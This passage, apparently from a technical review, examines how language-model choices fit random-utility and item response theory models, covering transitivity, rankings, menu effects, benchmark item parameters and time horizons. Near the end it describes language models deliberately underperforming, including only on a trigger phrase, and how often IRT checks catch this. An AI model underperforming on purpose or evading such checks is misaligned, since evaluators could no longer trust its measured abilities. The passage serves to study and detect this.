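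Each task has 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, which varied the wording and whether the model was given a role, such as a comedian. They labelled the items with random letters and sampled several answers each time. Reasoning models reasoned before answering.

To test strong transitivity, they ranked the items by overall win rate. For every three items, they measured how far the probability of the highest-ranked item beating the lowest-ranked fell short of the larger of the other two pairs' probabilities. In the table above, the shortfall is 15 percentage points when the person picks A over C 60% of the time. They compared the average shortfall with that of simulated choices from a single ranking with equal noise. In the simulation, the probability of winning rose with the difference in overall win rates along the best-fitting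 curve, which did not have to be logistic or normal.

The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling different wordings does not explain it. Its size varied greatly, with a median of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

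The paper's conclusion that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain such inconsistencies is too strong, because its definition of random utility covers only equal, independent noise. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item can violate strong transitivity, and the test does not distinguish such violations from cycles. The simulation also approximates each item's utility by its overall win rate. This works best when the utilities are close together, so part of the excess may come from the approximation.

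As an alternative, the researchers propose that each choice follows one of several rankings. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

where πₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking k, θᵢₖ is the utility of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of those choices that the model makes by tossing a coin. With one ranking and no coin tosses, this is the Boltzmann rule for pairs. The mixture as a whole is still a random utility model in the broad sense, since every choice follows some ranking.

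They allowed up to five rankings and summarised the weights by an effective number,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ)

Two equally common rankings give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The results were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
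| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, including three of the four tasks for each Gemma model. That ranking may still be a poor one. The researchers suggest that a model with partial knowledge of half-lives may switch between several mistaken orders, while one with no knowledge uses a single uninformative order.

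On factual questions, extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st among the 50 cities in its most common ranking and third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of choices. The model evidently treats Denver as huge on some attempts and small on others, perhaps because it recalls different facts along different reasoning paths. But reasoning paths can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers without reasoning first and still needed more than four rankings for half-lives.

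On the Moral Machine, the same method found about 2.6 rankings in the human answers. The most common one accounted for 59% of choices and gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and gave priority to doctors and executives. The method found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ranking.

More rankings mean more parameters, so the researchers tested the mixture on held-out pairs. It usually predicted these at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. On jokes and cities they were small or absent, even though the fitted mixture had more than one ranking for most models there. The effective number of rankings alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has several.

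Pairwise choices also give little information about which rankings a mixture contains. A model that picks each option in every pair half the time might follow A, B, C on half of its attempts and C, B, A on the others, or it might be indifferent. Because no single answer shows a whole ranking, the fit relies partly on prior assumptions to choose among the possibilities. In tests on simulated data, the fit recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the highest numbers in the table are the least certain. The fitting algorithm also converged poorly in four of the 28 cases.

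Correlated noise could produce the same choices. If a model gives more weight to lawbreaking on some attempts than on others, the utilities of everyone who crossed on a red light rise and fall together. That weight could vary continuously, even if it may be convenient to describe the variation as two rankings. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

For Gemma 3 12B on half-lives, the mixture model needed only one ranking, but the median excess shortfall was 4.1 points. Something other than a mixture of rankings must have produced that excess, perhaps unequal noise or the approximation in the simulation.

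### Sixty sets of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to five commercial and open-weight models. Each model read short descriptions of two situations and had to say which was morally worse. The situations covered violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, the US ambassador to Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans.

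Wasson and colleagues asked five models to choose between the principles in each of the 21 pairs that seven principles make. They repeated this in six bands of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the model's first token, so the figures have no sampling error. They tested whether each of the 60 sets could have come from a chooser with a ranking.

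| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, weakly | The higher-ranked violation gets at least 50% in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, decisively | The higher-ranked violation gets at least 90% in every pair | 8 |
| Mixture of rankings | Some mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the three tests on ten, six and five of its 12 sets, respectively. Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never passed the mixture test.

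The models passed the weak test 36 times out of 60, far more often than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues stress how often they failed. A model that picked a winner at random for each of the 21 pairs would almost never pass, because only 5,040 of the about 2.1 million possible sets of winners, or 0.24%, form a ranking.

Any Boltzmann chooser is a mixture of rankings, because its noisy utilities put the options in some order on each attempt. So no combination of utilities and β can reproduce the choice probabilities for the 47 sets that failed the mixture test, even with a separate β for each set.

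Some of those failures may be small. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, any mixture of rankings must pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 95% of the time fails the mixture test, even though its ranking is obvious. GPT-5.2 must have failed this way on some sets, because it passed the decisive test on more sets than the mixture test. The pass and fail counts do not show how far each set was from passing.

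Position bias can also produce a cycle in a model that has only one ranking. Suppose a model is asked which of two violations is worse. It rates C worse than B by 1 logit and B worse than A by 1 logit, and being listed first adds 1.5 logits. If the researcher lists A before B, B before C, and A before C, the log-odds are −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 for A over C. The model then usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. Averaging each pair over both orders removes the cycle and restores the true ranking.

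A strong position bias can have the opposite effect. If the situations in each pair appear in the order of a fixed list of the principles, a model that always picks the first situation will pass the decisive test with a perfect ranking. Swapping the order will reverse that ranking.

Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity band. In one band, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other.

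They also averaged all 12 probabilities for each pair, as many researchers do. With the averaged data, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged data did not match any of the model's separate sets. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averaged data despite failing it on every set.

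Pooling makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so if every set of choices passes, their average does too, and sets that fail can still average to a pass. Averaging also moves probabilities towards 50%, where the inequality for mixtures is easy to satisfy. Pooling can make the test for a single ranking either easier or harder to pass. For example, one set might give 90% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 90% for A over C, and another 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set fits one ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle.

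Wasson and colleagues call the pooled ranking an artefact of aggregation. This is convincing for the average over severity bands, which combines choices about different situations, but less convincing for the average over orders, which is a standard way to remove position bias and may reveal a ranking that the bias had hidden. They pooled over both at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. The shared ranking may also reflect the materials, since human raters judged the physical-harm examples more severe than the loyalty examples in every band.

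### Why the two studies disagree

*Multiple latent orderings* favours a mixture of rankings, while Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture fitted fewer sets than a single ranking did. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different tests. The first study tested only whether the mixture predicted held-out choices better than one Bradley–Terry ranking, which a mixture can easily do without matching 21 probabilities exactly, as the second study required.

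Studies also differ in how they test for a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues required only weak transitivity, so many of the 36 sets that passed could still have violated strong transitivity.

How the researchers obtained the probabilities probably also matters. Sampling answers from a reasoning model averages over its reasoning paths, so if different paths lead to different rankings, the resulting probabilities are a mixture. A first-token probability comes from a single calculation, with no paths to average over. It is also often close to 0 or 1, where the limits on mixtures are strictest.

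Pooling also favours the mixture in the first study, which fitted its rankings to choices combined over four prompts and both orders, because one of those rankings could partly reflect a particular wording or position. The separate analyses by prompt and order still found shortfalls from strong transitivity, but they do not show that the fitted rankings would persist without pooling.

The studies also used different models and items, and a model may choose more consistently when comparing city sizes than when judging whether cheating is worse than disloyalty. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to run both analyses on the same models and choices, with reasoning on and off.

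### Red buses and blue buses

The Boltzmann rule also implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. Choices between pairs aren't enough to test this.

In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. A company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its paint. The three options have equal utility, so the Boltzmann rule gives each a third of the trips, and driving falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other trips between the two buses. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's axiom in 1960.

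The wrong prediction comes from assuming independent noise. The Boltzmann rule adds separate noise to each bus, which gives the buses two chances to score higher than the car. If the commuter is reacting to buses in general, both buses should share the same noise. A random utility model with correlated noise can allow for this, but the Boltzmann rule can't.

Buchanan and Foster tested independence in their portfolio experiment. They offered each model two portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either, which no investor who likes return and dislikes risk would choose. They scored the change D in the log-odds between the original two as 2/(1 + exp|D|), which is 1 if the odds do not change and approaches 0 as the change grows. They also checked triples of portfolios for cycles, after correcting for position.

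The last column below gives the change in log-odds that corresponds to each model's average score. It is only a rough guide, because the change varied across menus.

| Model | Triples without a cycle | Independence score | Equivalent change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 0.920 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 98.7% | 0.802 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0.503 | 1.09 |
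| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7% | 0.498 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.301 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.8% | 0.122 | 2.73 |

A change of 2.73 turns even odds into about 15 to 1. So a model's pairwise rankings of portfolios can be almost perfectly consistent while the strength of its preference depends heavily on an option it would never choose. Buchanan and Foster point out that such an option affects the final choice only when the original options are close.

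The scores don't show which models are least sensitive to irrelevant options, because the size of D also depends on how strongly a model's logits respond to utility. Gemma's respond far more strongly than Llama's. In utility terms, the added portfolio shifted Gemma's preference by the equivalent of roughly 2 percentage points of expected return and Llama's by about 4, which reverses their order by score. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in the target strength of the logits' response to utility, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50 as the target rose from 1 to 2 to 4.

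Position bias and sensitivity to the menu may be related, since some of the models with the most severe position bias also had the lowest independence scores. Training can reduce sensitivity to the menu. Llama scored 0.36 when trained towards a nearly risk-neutral utility without a penalty for changes in the odds. Adding terms that penalised such changes and other inconsistencies, along with more training data, raised its score to 0.95.

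### How much an added option changes the odds

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju's *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) reports a much larger test of a single system, Jev. This commercial model returns a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made almost 300,000 calls. In most calls, Jev classified a customer's message by its purpose.

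For each message, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding a third label. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so they subtracted that variation from the estimated shift. On the two main datasets, even adding an unrelated news topic that received no more than 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by a root mean square of 0.20–0.23. The noise in the same comparison was 0.15–0.17. Adding a label similar to one of the original two shifted the log-odds by 0.24–0.32.

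These shifts are modest. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. On the banking dataset, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for only 5–6% of messages. But the analysis of shifts covered only messages where the two original labels each had at least 5% of the probability, about a quarter of the total, so it provides little evidence about easier cases.

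Another test adapted the bus problem by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability was 65.6% before the addition. Under the Boltzmann rule it should have fallen to about 49%, and if the paraphrase simply shared the wrong label's probability, it should have stayed the same. It fell to 64.0%, close to the second prediction. However, the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, not the half that an even split would give. Jev treated the two wordings as partial substitutes, which neither the Boltzmann rule nor an even split predicts.

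When lists were padded with unrelated labels, the shift grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, and accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Utilities fitted to one list will therefore predict choices from a much longer list less reliably.

Jev is not an ordinary chatbot, so the exact figures may not carry over. For comparison, Rajput and colleagues gave the same lists to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model, and read the probabilities it assigned to the option names. Adding one option shifted its log-odds by 0.70–1.10, considerably more than for Jev.

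When a language model reads all the options together, the odds between two of them need not stay fixed as other options are added, because the model's calculation for each answer can use the whole list. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on shuffled lists, then added one irrelevant option to each question. About 3% of answers switched from one original option to another. Choosing the most disruptive of ten irrelevant options for each question would have caused such a switch on about 12% of questions.

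Teng and colleagues enforced independence by scoring each option from the question and that option alone, then using the Boltzmann formula to turn the scores into probabilities. With this method, adding an irrelevant option never changed the choice among the original ones. Average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the version that processed the options together.

Rajput and colleagues tried something similar by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the shifts, but accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The difference may come from training, since Teng and colleagues trained their models to score options separately, while Rajput and colleagues could not retrain Jev.

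Scoring each option separately brings back the bus problem. Teng and colleagues note that an added copy of an option gets about the same score as the original and reduces every other option's probability by the same proportion. Their method also works poorly for questions whose right answer depends on the other options, such as finding the odd one out. A model should violate independence when answering such questions.

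The length of the list also matters when researchers use β to measure ability. When Rajput and colleagues padded the lists, using labels from the same task where possible, Jev's accuracy was 85.4% with two options and 83.9% with 255. If the correct label has utility 1 and every wrong label 0, the first figure gives β = 1.77, which predicts an accuracy of about 2% with 255 options. Most of that gap comes from giving every wrong label the same utility, not from a failure of independence. The two-option lists already contained the most tempting wrong label, and nearly all the labels added later were easy to reject.

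## Item response theory against a single rationality parameter

Benchmark questions differ in difficulty, and a single β per language model can barely account for that. Exam designers have long handled such differences with item response theory (IRT), which explains right and wrong answers by the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question, or item. Researchers now fit the same formulas to benchmark results, with language models as the test-takers. The single-β model is a special case of one of these formulas, so we can identify its assumptions and check them against the IRT results.

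### β as a special case

Take a question i with two options, and let Δᵢ be the utility of the correct option minus that of the wrong one. Under the Boltzmann rule, a language model m with rationality parameter βₘ answers correctly with log-odds of

βₘΔᵢ

The simplest IRT formula, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θₘ and each question a difficulty bᵢ. The log-odds of a correct answer are

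θₘ − bᵢ

so a question's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aᵢ > 0, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability:

aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)

If every bᵢ is zero, this is the Boltzmann rule, with aᵢ as the utility gap and θₘ as β. The shared difficulty need not be zero, because adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties changes no prediction. So the Boltzmann rule lets questions differ in discrimination but gives them all the same difficulty. The Rasch model does the reverse. When researchers read β as competence and give every correct answer utility 1 and every wrong one utility 0, all two-option questions have the same discrimination and the same difficulty.

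If every difficulty is set to zero, β is not negative, and the correct option has the higher utility, the log-odds of a correct answer are never negative, so no language model can score below 50% on any two-option question. A question with a larger utility gap is also easier for every language model with β above zero, so the order of difficulty is the same for all of these models.

The two-parameter model has neither restriction. Suppose question 1 has a = 2 and b = 1, and question 2 has a = 0.5 and b = 0.

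| Ability θ | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

Question 1 could be a trick question, with a wrong answer that weak language models tend to choose and strong ones don't. No choice of β and Δ reproduces this table. The weakest model scores 50% on question 2, so either its β or the question's Δ must be zero. Δ can't be zero, because then the strongest model would also score 50%. The weakest model must therefore have β = 0, but then it would score 50% on question 1 too, and it scores 12%.

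With k options, and every wrong one worse than the correct one by Δᵢ, the log-odds under the Boltzmann rule become

βₘΔᵢ − ln(k − 1)

This is the two-parameter model with a difficulty of ln(k − 1)/Δᵢ, so questions now have difficulties, but the gap and the number of options determine them completely. If two questions have different numbers of options, the one with lower accuracy at one β can have higher accuracy at another. A ten-option question with a gap of 2 goes from 10% accuracy at β = 0 to 86% at β = 2, while a two-option question with a gap of 0.5 goes from 50% to 73%.

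Two four-option questions can also reverse their order of difficulty as β changes if their wrong options differ in utility. Suppose the first question has a near miss that is 0.5 worse than the correct answer and two absurd options that are 5 worse, while the second has three wrong options that are each 1 worse. The first is easier at β = 1 (62% accuracy against 48%) and harder at β = 4 (88% against 95%). The other restriction holds for any utilities that rank the correct option highest. No wrong option can then be more likely than the correct one, so accuracy is at least 1/k.

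The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor cᵢ:

P = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

With a floor of 0.25, the chance of success on question 1 rises from 12% to 34% at θ = 0, and from 88% to 91% at θ = 2. Fixing the floor at 1/k for every question would again rule out predicted scores below chance. Researchers normally estimate the floor instead, so a question with a tempting wrong answer can have a floor below 1/k.

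### Questions that everyone gets wrong

Real benchmarks contain questions on which language models score below chance. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 language models to 513 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. All 29 models failed on 85 of the 513 questions.

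If each language model had at least a 1/k chance of answering a question with k options correctly, and erred independently, all 29 would be very unlikely to fail the same 85 questions. With five options per question, we would expect all 29 to fail fewer than one question, and with ten options, at most about 24. The actual number of options ranged from 2 to 21, and nearly all the questions would need to be near the upper end to explain 85. The exam's makers had kept only questions that earlier language models could not reliably answer. That would favour questions with small utility gaps, but under the Boltzmann rule it could not push later models below chance. Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key could do so.

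In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether difficulty alone is enough to describe how questions differ. They collected one answer per prompt from each of up to 192 language models, using 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. A "correct" answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, usually refusing a harmful request, so θ measures a model's tendency to behave that way rather than its knowledge or skill.

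On all eight benchmarks, a likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model's assumption that every question has the same discrimination. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. This variation also counts against the strictest single-β model, which gives every question the same gap and the same difficulty. A version with a free gap for each question already allows discrimination to vary, so this result doesn't count against it, but evidence of scores below chance does.

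The rejection of the Rasch model is less decisive than its p-values (all below 10⁻¹⁰⁹) make it look. The Rasch model did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, a criterion for choosing between models. With 170 test-takers, BIC adds a penalty of about 5 for every extra parameter, and the two-parameter model needs hundreds of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to this penalty. But 170 test-takers is a small sample, and the test treats them as independent even though many are closely related, such as successive versions of Qwen.

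Discrimination estimates are also unstable when so few models are tested. When the researchers split the language models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised this to 68%. Some of the apparent variation in discrimination, though probably not all of it, is therefore due to small samples.

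A guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because its automated judge is lenient on some prompts. Floors should matter less on tasks like these, which ask for a written reply, than on multiple-choice questions.

### What the probability in the formula describes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each language model each question once, at temperature zero. If the fitted model gives a language model a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, that means about 70% of answers are correct when language models of that ability face questions with those parameters. It doesn't mean that this language model would be right on 70% of retries. If its greedy answer never changes, it would be right every time or wrong every time. Likewise, a steep curve shows that a question separates strong language models from weak ones cleanly, not that any of them answers it consistently.

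Retrying is a separate source of variation, the one the bias–variance split measures. In the same study, services often returned different answers on a retry, even at temperature zero. When the researchers collected answers again, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts for a benchmark with a stable automated judge, and on 25% for TruthfulQA, where a small wording change could move an answer across the scoring threshold.

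One way to get more from each question is to use the probability that a language model gives to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit a two-parameter model to such probabilities and to ordinary right-or-wrong scores at the same time. If μ is the probability that the two-parameter model predicts and y is the observation, their method maximises the sum of

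y log μ + (1 − y) log(1 − μ)

When y is a right-or-wrong score of 1 or 0, this is the usual log-likelihood, but y can also be a probability between 0 and 1. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both score 1 under greedy decoding, but here they score 0.51 and 0.99.

The method assumes that both kinds of observation have the same average for a given ability and question. Greedy scoring can break that assumption. In the earlier example of true-or-false questions, the average probability of a correct answer was 2/3 but greedy accuracy was 3/4, so a joint fit would give a language model a higher ability just because it was scored greedily. When Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong scores from another, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. This mismatch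 could be one cause, although the leaderboards' evaluation procedures may also differ in other ways.

Takayama and Shimizu also point out that asking the same language model again reduces noise but doesn't add a test-taker. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination depend mainly on how many different language models have answered. In their simulations, adding test-takers scored with probabilities improved these estimates more efficiently than adding test-takers scored right or wrong. Adding noisy right-or-wrong scores to a precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gives every observation equal weight. Reasoning models usually don't provide these probabilities.

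### Language models that are good at different things

The Boltzmann rule and the two-parameter model also both require a language model with a higher β or θ than another to have a better chance of answering each question correctly. The questions can differ, but the models' ranking must be the same on all of them.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested an alternative on 1,348 open language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. They place every language model and every question on a two-dimensional map, and subtract the distance between them from the Rasch log-odds:

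θₘ − bᵢ − distance(m, i)

Two language models of equal ability can then do well on different questions. With θ = 1 and b = 0, a model at a distance of 0.5 from a question has a 62% chance of answering it correctly, while a model at a distance of 3 has a 12% chance. The second model can have the advantage on a question elsewhere on the map.

Luo and colleagues fitted the map without telling it which answers were correct, but questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. The reason is easiest to see in Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no questions:

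| Language model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma both score close to 50%, so their fitted β on these questions is about zero, the value for random guessing. But their results are what we would see if each model gave the same answer to every question. No pair of β values could produce these results, because the model with the higher β would have to do at least as well as the other on both groups of questions.

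Differences also appear between tasks. Luo and colleagues compared a small Phi-3 model with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose total scores differ by only 14 questions. On 2,158 questions, one model was right and the other wrong. That count is weak evidence against a shared order, since two independent test-takers with a 56% chance on every question would disagree on about 2,800. The differences by task are much better evidence. Phi scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives, where DeepSeek scored 56%. On geometric shapes, Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. Noise around a shared order could not produce reversals that large across whole tasks.

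The map also improves predictions of held-out answers. Luo and colleagues started with a baseline that gave each of 100 language models its own tendency for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the average log loss from 0.354 to 0.332, and predictions improved on all ten sets of held-out answers they tried.

This structure depends partly on how evaluators score answers. In a second experiment with 18 language models and four benchmarks, the researchers kept the prompt the same and scored either the option labels, such as A or B, or the text of the options. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when they scored the labels. Preferences for particular letters probably aren't the whole explanation. When the researchers moved the labels to different options, the language models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in 19%.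 The options stayed in the same positions, so some of that 57% could be position bias.

Correcting for such tendencies can change a ranking substantially. When Luo and colleagues removed each language model's estimated tendency to do well on particular correct answers, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median move was 61 places. Luo and colleagues don't claim that the corrected ranking is better. In the second experiment, a similar correction for labels lowered the correlation with the ranking from scoring option text, from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 language models.

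### What researchers gain from question parameters

In the two-parameter model, the amount that a question reveals about ability is its Fisher information,

aᵢ²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer. It is greatest where P is 50%. Question 1 in the earlier example, with a = 2 and b = 1, has an information of 1 for a language model with θ = 1 but only 0.07 at θ = 3, where success is almost certain. Question 2, with a = 0.5, never exceeds 0.06. If every question had the same options and the same utility gap, as in the strictest single-β model, they would all be equally informative and there would be no reason to choose one over another.

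Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use item response theory to choose questions one at a time. They estimated the parameters of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. To test a new model, they ask the question that is most informative at the model's current estimated ability, update the estimate and repeat. Weak models therefore get easier questions than strong ones.

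They tried this on saved copies of six language models at different stages of training. In one test, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that covers the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that also used ten. Scores also fluctuated less from one stage of training to the next, with their measure of variation falling from 28.3 to 10.7. The predictions improved because they replaced accuracy with estimated ability, and the scores were steadier because they adapted the questions.

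The same formula shows where a benchmark can't measure well. Sharma and colleagues found that the information in their subset of Humanity's Last Exam was highest at moderate abilities and dropped sharply above θ = 0, where the strongest language models were. Small score differences among the strongest models are therefore less reliable than equal differences among lower-scoring ones. With only 29 test-takers, the peak shifted each time they refitted the item response model.

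Question parameters can also help detect when a language model is not answering as it usually does. As the second section noted, a language model that deliberately gets some answers wrong can have the same β as a less able one. But if it fails easy questions and passes hard ones, the two-parameter model assigns its pattern of answers a low probability, whatever its total score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing language models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary language models, the method detected at least 80% of these selective runs under every wording of the instruction.

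When the instruction applied to every prompt, the method caught only 35% of runs. A model that is uniformly more cautious looks like an ordinary one with a higher θ, so an auditor needs a record of its earlier θ to notice the change. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. These models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

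### Parameters that change in translation

If Δᵢ is the utility gap between a question's options, it should stay the same when the question is translated, since the options and the correct answer don't change. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) checked this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 language models of up to 20 billion parameters. They fitted a separate IRT model to each of eleven language versions of a set of grade-school maths problems and seven versions of a general-knowledge test.

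Kendall's W measures agreement between languages, and is 1 when every language puts the questions in the same order. Agreement on difficulty was fairly high, with W at 0.53 for maths and between 0.42 and 0.64 for the six subject areas of the knowledge test. For discrimination, W was 0.19 for maths and between 0.13 and 0.32 for the knowledge test. Random orders would give an average W of one divided by the number of languages, which is about 0.09 for maths and 0.14 for the knowledge test, so in at least one subject agreement on discrimination was no better than chance.

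Estimation error doesn't seem to be the main reason, because estimates from two halves of the set of language models agreed well within each language. A question's discrimination appears to depend on both the question and how the language models handle the language it is asked in, which makes it hard to interpret as a property of the options.

An IRT model that fits the data better can be worse at choosing questions for a shorter test. Dhar and colleagues used each IRT model to pick the most informative half of the questions, then checked whether that half ranked held-out language models in the same order as the full test. On the knowledge test, the median correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 for the Rasch model, 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model, although the richer models usually fitted the data better.

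### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR uses a close relative of these formulas for its best-known measure of progress. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a logistic curve to its success rate. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If tᵢ is the human time for task i and hₘ is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, the log-odds of success are

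sₘ(ln hₘ − ln tᵢ)

The logarithm of hₘ, the agent's 50% time horizon, takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the time humans need for the task takes the place of difficulty. Unlike in most IRT studies, difficulty here is based on human times, so it doesn't depend on which AI systems have taken the test. The slope sₘ is also specific to the agent rather than the task. It works much like β, with a utility gap that turns negative once a task is longer than the horizon.

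The slope can be shallow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimates that the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks lasting 27 minutes. These estimates imply a slope of 0.58, so the chance of success falls from 50% to 40% when the task is twice as long, and is still 21% when it is ten times as long.

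Because each agent has its own slope, two curves can cross. Suppose another agent had the same 80% horizon as Claude Opus 4.5, 27 minutes, but a 50% horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. Its curve would be steeper, and it would beat Claude Opus 4.5 on five-minute tasks, 94% to 91%. Which agent is better would then depend on task length, so neither the horizon nor the slope would be enough to rank them.

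METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of the tasks. The 50% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks GPT-5 can do, and a retry would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

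In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeats the earlier estimate of a doubling every 7 months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024.

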